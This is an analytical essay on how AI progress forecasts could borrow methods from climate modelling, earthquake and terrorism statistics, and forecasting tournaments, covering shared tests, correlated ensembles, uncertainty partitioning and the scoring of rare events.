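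In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecast dates slightly earlier again (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues said it would probably arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

Forecasters who repeatedly revise in the same direction may be reacting too slowly to evidence, since anyone who can foresee the next revision should make it now. Three revisions are too few to establish this, because three random revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that many people who changed their forecasts in November were correcting an earlier failure to update.

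A record of past forecasts is most useful if forecasters grade it the same way each time. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress had been 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about two-thirds in its earlier review. But it had dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the increase isn't enough to show that progress had moved closer to the scenario's pace.

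### Shared tests

Climate research groups build different models. If each group also designs its own test, nobody can tell whether the results differ because of the models or the tests. Climate scientists deal with this through model intercomparison projects, in which every group runs the same experiment and publishes its results in the same format.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) describes such a project for AI climate models. Six groups submitted eight models. Developers could train them only on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2014. Each group then gave its models the observed sea temperatures and simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, so the last ten years tested the models on a period outside their training data.

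The organizers also barred developers from giving the models carbon dioxide levels. Carbon dioxide rises so steadily that a model can use it as a calendar and memorize when events such as major El Niños occurred. Fitting AI progress to calendar years creates a related problem, because the date stands in for investment, computing power and research effort. The forecast can fail if the trend in any of these changes.

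*Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) reports that the AI models it evaluated typically reproduced average climate patterns better than a conventional physical model, and the best had half its error for variables such as near-surface air temperature. But some greatly underestimated the warming trend. In tests with sea temperatures raised everywhere by 2 or 4°C, the AI models' results diverged, and some were physically implausible.

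The conventional model's results ended in 2014, so the comparison included no physical model for the test decade. One AI model's training data also included the first 18 months of that decade. Beucler and colleagues consider success on this historical test necessary but not sufficient for a credible climate model.

A similar project for AI progress could give several teams the same data and ask them to forecast the same measures at the same dates. Those dates would have to be in the future, because the teams already know what happened in the past. The teams could also forecast how AI would progress if growth in computing power halved. Nobody could score those forecasts unless growth did halve, but large disagreements would reveal different assumptions about what drives progress.

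Organizers would have to keep teams from tuning their methods to the test. Bröcker and colleagues note that standard test data make comparisons fairer but can encourage overfitting. If teams are tested on data that don't exist yet, they can't fit their methods to the answers. After several rounds, though, they may learn to predict the chosen index better than the abilities it is meant to represent.

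### How much to trust agreement between forecasts

An ensemble's spread is a useful guide to how wrong a forecast might be only if the differences among its members match the real uncertainty.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the AI models in AIMIP with five physical models. For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between the AI models was about a third of that between the physical models, probably because developers trained all the AI models on the same record. The variance between the AI models roughly doubled when the sea was 2°C warmer, a condition outside that record.

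A narrower spread isn't always worse. The physical models had larger biases than the AI models, and their combined spread was too wide for the observed climate, while the AI models' spread was too narrow. AI models trained on the same record may agree about the past because they have all learned it well, but their agreement is weaker evidence about conditions outside that record.

Forecasts of AI progress also draw on a shared record, mostly METR's task horizons and a few benchmark indices. In August the AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder would arrive by extrapolating three measures: the task horizon, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers. The three dates were similar, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence.

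We can calculate how much reassurance such agreement provides. If *n* forecasts have errors of equal variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the average forecast's error is

σ² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) ÷ *n*)

Averaging three forecasts with independent errors would cut the typical error by 42%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would cut it by only 7%, and adding more forecasts of the same kind could never increase that reduction beyond about 11%.

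We don't know how strongly the three methods are correlated. They use different data, but the same people estimated the parameters, and all three feed into one model of how AI research speeds up. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it may have unconsciously chosen parameters that fitted its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first. Teams working separately with different models would provide a better check.

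### Why measuring the present helps less

Better measurements of the atmosphere extend weather forecasts because they reduce the starting error, which keeps doubling as the forecast runs. A steady trend doesn't magnify its starting error. If someone overestimates today's AI task horizon by a factor of two but has the right growth rate, the forecast for any later date will also be too high by a factor of two.

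An error in the growth rate has a larger effect over time. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is one doubling for today's task horizon and one doubling per year for its growth, roughly what METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and its three trend estimates suggest. If the two errors are independent, and we ignore future shocks, the typical error after *τ* years is

√(1 + *τ*²) doublings

Measuring today's task horizon perfectly would reduce this error by 29% at one year but only by about 5% at three.

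Better measurement can still be valuable when estimates of the present vary enormously, as they do for coding uplift. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

The same calculation gives 13 months if uplift is already 4, as a survey of Anthropic's employees suggested, and 44 months if it is only 1.04, the bottom of the range in a METR study. The survey's figure may be too high, because employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Repeating a reliable measurement would also improve the estimate of the growth rate, which matters more for distant dates.

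### Separating chance, models and choices

Conditional projections let climate scientists check a model's physics separately from the emissions it assumed. The method requires a measurable input and a fairly stable relationship between that input and the outcome.

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, used 15 climate models and three emissions paths to separate three causes of uncertainty. Natural variability makes some years or decades warmer than others without any outside influence. Models differ in how much warming they predict from the same emissions. Human choices determine which emissions path the world follows. If the three are independent, their variances add up to the total:

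*V*(total) = *V*(natural) + *V*(models) + *V*(choices)

For average temperatures in the next decade, natural variability accounted for 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions. By the fourth decade, differences between models dominated almost everywhere. By the ninth, uncertainty about human choices dominated across much of the globe, though model differences still mattered more near the poles.

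Better ocean measurements can reduce uncertainty from natural variability for only about a decade ahead, while better models can help at any horizon. Climate research can't settle what people will choose to emit.

Hawkins and Sutton acknowledge that the existing models probably didn't cover the full range of plausible responses and that they used only three paths. They expect better estimates to change the percentages but not the main pattern.

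We can divide the uncertainty about AI in a similar way. Some of it comes from chance, such as the timing of discoveries and noise in the tests. Some comes from differences between models of progress, such as whether growth is exponential or faster. Some comes from human choices, including investment, regulation and pauses.

In an invented example, the task horizon doubles every four months under one model of progress and every six under another. The two possible policies are uninterrupted development and a pause that stops all progress during the second year. If all four combinations are equally likely and chance adds a typical error of one doubling, the variance divides as follows.

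| Source of uncertainty | Share after one year | Share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and measurement | 80% | 24% |
| Differences between models | 20% | 37% |
| Human choices | 0% | 37% |

The remaining 2% or so after three years arises because a pause costs more doublings when progress is faster.

The percentages depend on the invented inputs, but the example illustrates that human choices can matter much sooner for AI than for climate. Hawkins and Sutton found that emissions choices contributed little to the uncertainty in climate projections for about the first 30 years because the climate responds slowly. A pause in AI training could affect progress within months.

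The choices also probably depend on the rate of progress. Rapid progress may provoke restrictions or attract investment, so simply adding the variances would give the wrong total.

The AI Futures Project clarified in August that its forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already been assuming this, although the group's documents suggested that their forecasts allowed for slowdowns. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

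These projections are conditional, but their condition is harder to check than a level of carbon dioxide. If the automated coder arrives late, the forecasters could blame regulation while critics blame the forecast. Publishing the assumed path of computing power would help, because others could later rerun the model with the real figures. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, said some of the model's inputs were rough and nobody had updated them since December.

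Readers also need to convert a conditional forecast before using it for planning. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

Mowshowitz sees a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI will be able to replace human researchers in 2027. He adds that such timelines would lengthen if companies or governments acted to limit progress.

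### Rates for rare events

Seismologists estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the many small ones, and Aaron Clauset, an American computer scientist, and colleagues applied similar mathematics to terrorism. Among attacks that killed at least some minimum number of people *x*₀, the proportion that killed at least *x* roughly followed a power law:

*P*(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*x* ÷ *x*₀)^(−*k*)

For terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968, *k* was about 1.4, so attacks at least ten times as deadly were about 25 times rarer. In 2013 Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated an 11 to 35% chance that attacks over those four decades would include at least one as deadly as the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the event was unusual but not an exception to the earlier pattern.

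The estimate depends heavily on *k*. Among 1,000 attacks that each kill at least ten people, the chance that at least one kills 3,000 or more is about 45% if *k* is 1.3, 29% if it is 1.4, and 18% if it is 1.5. Clauset and Woodard's forecast for the following decade also depended on how many attacks would occur, so they considered cases in which the number fell, stayed the same or rose.

The same method could estimate the chance of a very harmful AI incident from many smaller ones. Several organizations collect reports of these incidents, including the AI Incident Database, which has published reports of harm from AI since 2020. But its totals also depend on what journalists notice and what people choose to submit, so an increase in reports doesn't necessarily mean an equal increase in harm.

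The larger problem is that the rate of incidents is unlikely to stay stable while people give more capable systems more work and more access to computers. Suppose there are ten serious incidents this year. Over the next five years, there would be 50 at a constant rate, but 620 if the number doubled every year. With *k* at 1.4, the chance that at least one of them is 1,000 or more times as severe as the minimum rises from about 0.3% to 4%.

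Better safeguards could lower the rate, and more capable AI could change *k* by making severe incidents a larger share of the total. Forecasters can partly allow for growing use by estimating incidents per million hours of operation, as transport authorities count crashes per kilometre driven. They would then need to forecast hours of use and check whether the rate per hour stays constant across generations of AI. Extrapolating from smaller incidents to a kind of harm that has never occurred, such as AI permanently taking control from people, also requires assuming that similar causes produce both.

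### Simple and combined forecasts

Political forecasters have no equivalent of the equations of motion, so they rely heavily on judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from political and economic experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the predictions were often little better than chance and that even the good ones rarely beat simple extrapolation. His findings are a strong reason to compare expert forecasts of AI with a trend line.

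Tetlock later identified superforecasters, people who did much better in tournaments with clearly worded questions that mostly resolved within about a year. Their success depended partly on frequent feedback and on combining many people's forecasts. People forecasting AI can use both methods for short-term questions.

Spyros Makridakis began a series of competitions that tested forecasting methods on large collections of mostly business and economic data. In the fourth, held in 2018, competitors forecast 100,000 time series. Twelve of the 17 most accurate entries combined several methods. The winner combined a standard statistical method with a neural network, while all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a simple average of three statistical methods. Machine learning did much better in the next competition, which used detailed sales data from Walmart, so simple methods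 don't always win.

These results support simple methods when data are scarce, as they are for AI. A forecaster can also combine several trends. For example, METR's three growth rates imply three different task horizons for one year after Opus 4.6. Their geometric mean, the natural average for growth by multiplication, is about 91 hours. This isn't much more reliable than the middle forecast of 83 hours, because all three forecasts use the same recent models.

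A method that works on many business series can also rest on assumptions that don't suit AI. One of the three statistical methods in the competition's average assumes that a trend will gradually fade. This assumption often improves sales forecasts, but it would have made forecasts of AI progress worse after the acceleration of 2024.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub shows how combined forecasting can work in an emergency. From April 2020, more than 90 research groups submitted forecasts in a common format, and the organizers combined the eligible ones into an ensemble. For most of the period they used the median, so one extreme forecast had little effect. For example, if five models predict 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 6,000 deaths, the mean is 2,040 but the median is 1,100.

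In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated the forecasts of deaths. About two-thirds of the individual models beat a baseline that assumed roughly no change, and the ensemble was the most consistently accurate. Errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead. The hub could score forecasts quickly because new death counts arrived every week. A similar hub for AI could collect forecasts of several capability measures each quarter, but it would have far fewer results to score them against, and it would need the organizations that run the tests to publish comparable scores on a regular schedule.

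### Why long-range AI questions are a poor fit

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere, a forecaster in the group Samotsvety, includes slow feedback among the difficulties. Another is that people who learn from short-term questions that things usually change slowly may apply that lesson to long-term questions, where it can mislead them. Sempere quotes Tetlock as writing that the accuracy of the experts he studied fell towards chance about five years ahead.

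Sempere also cites a 2023 study in which experts forecasting slow-moving political developments over 25 years achieved a Brier score of 0.07. A low score on slow-moving questions doesn't establish that experts can forecast fast-changing technology. Always saying 50% would score a much worse 0.25, but that may be too easy a benchmark. If only 8% of the events in a set of questions happen, always saying 8% scores about 0.07 without any knowledge of the individual cases.

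Scoring is a weak test of forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, which takes 50 years on average, a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who correctly says 2%. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.0200 and 0.0196. A logarithmic score would give the 0% forecast an infinite penalty, but only after the catastrophe.

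Some questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, also resolve too late to be useful. Others give forecasters poor incentives. If AI makes everyone extremely rich, a prize for having predicted it will be worth little to the winner. A forecast of high risk can lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts, and once they have acted, nobody can score a forecast of what would have happened if they hadn't.

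Vague terms are another problem. Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. Even the AI Futures Project's careful definition of an automated coder depends on what a company would choose if it had to give up either its engineers or its AI, and no company is likely to face that choice. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, but this takes more work and still leaves terms such as "disempowering humanity" ambiguous.

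Sempere suspects that AI forecasters may not have thought of the correct hypothesis, as many failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Using scenarios instead, as Naik preferred, doesn't remove this problem, and Sempere thinks it could make it worse if the scenarios rest on stronger assumptions about the future or give people no way to notice that all of them are wrong.

Despite these objections, Sempere thinks forecasting compares reasonably well with other ways of thinking about AI's future, such as theoretical books or deferring to prominent thinkers. He suggests, as one option, giving more weight to the long-term forecasts of people who do well on short-term questions. He calls this a "Faustian bargain" because skill at one-year forecasts may not carry over to twenty-year ones. The superforecasters who thought it unlikely that AI would win a mathematics gold medal early had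 earned their records mostly on questions about politics and economics. Weighting people by their record on AI questions would test the idea better, and the first such records now span a few years.
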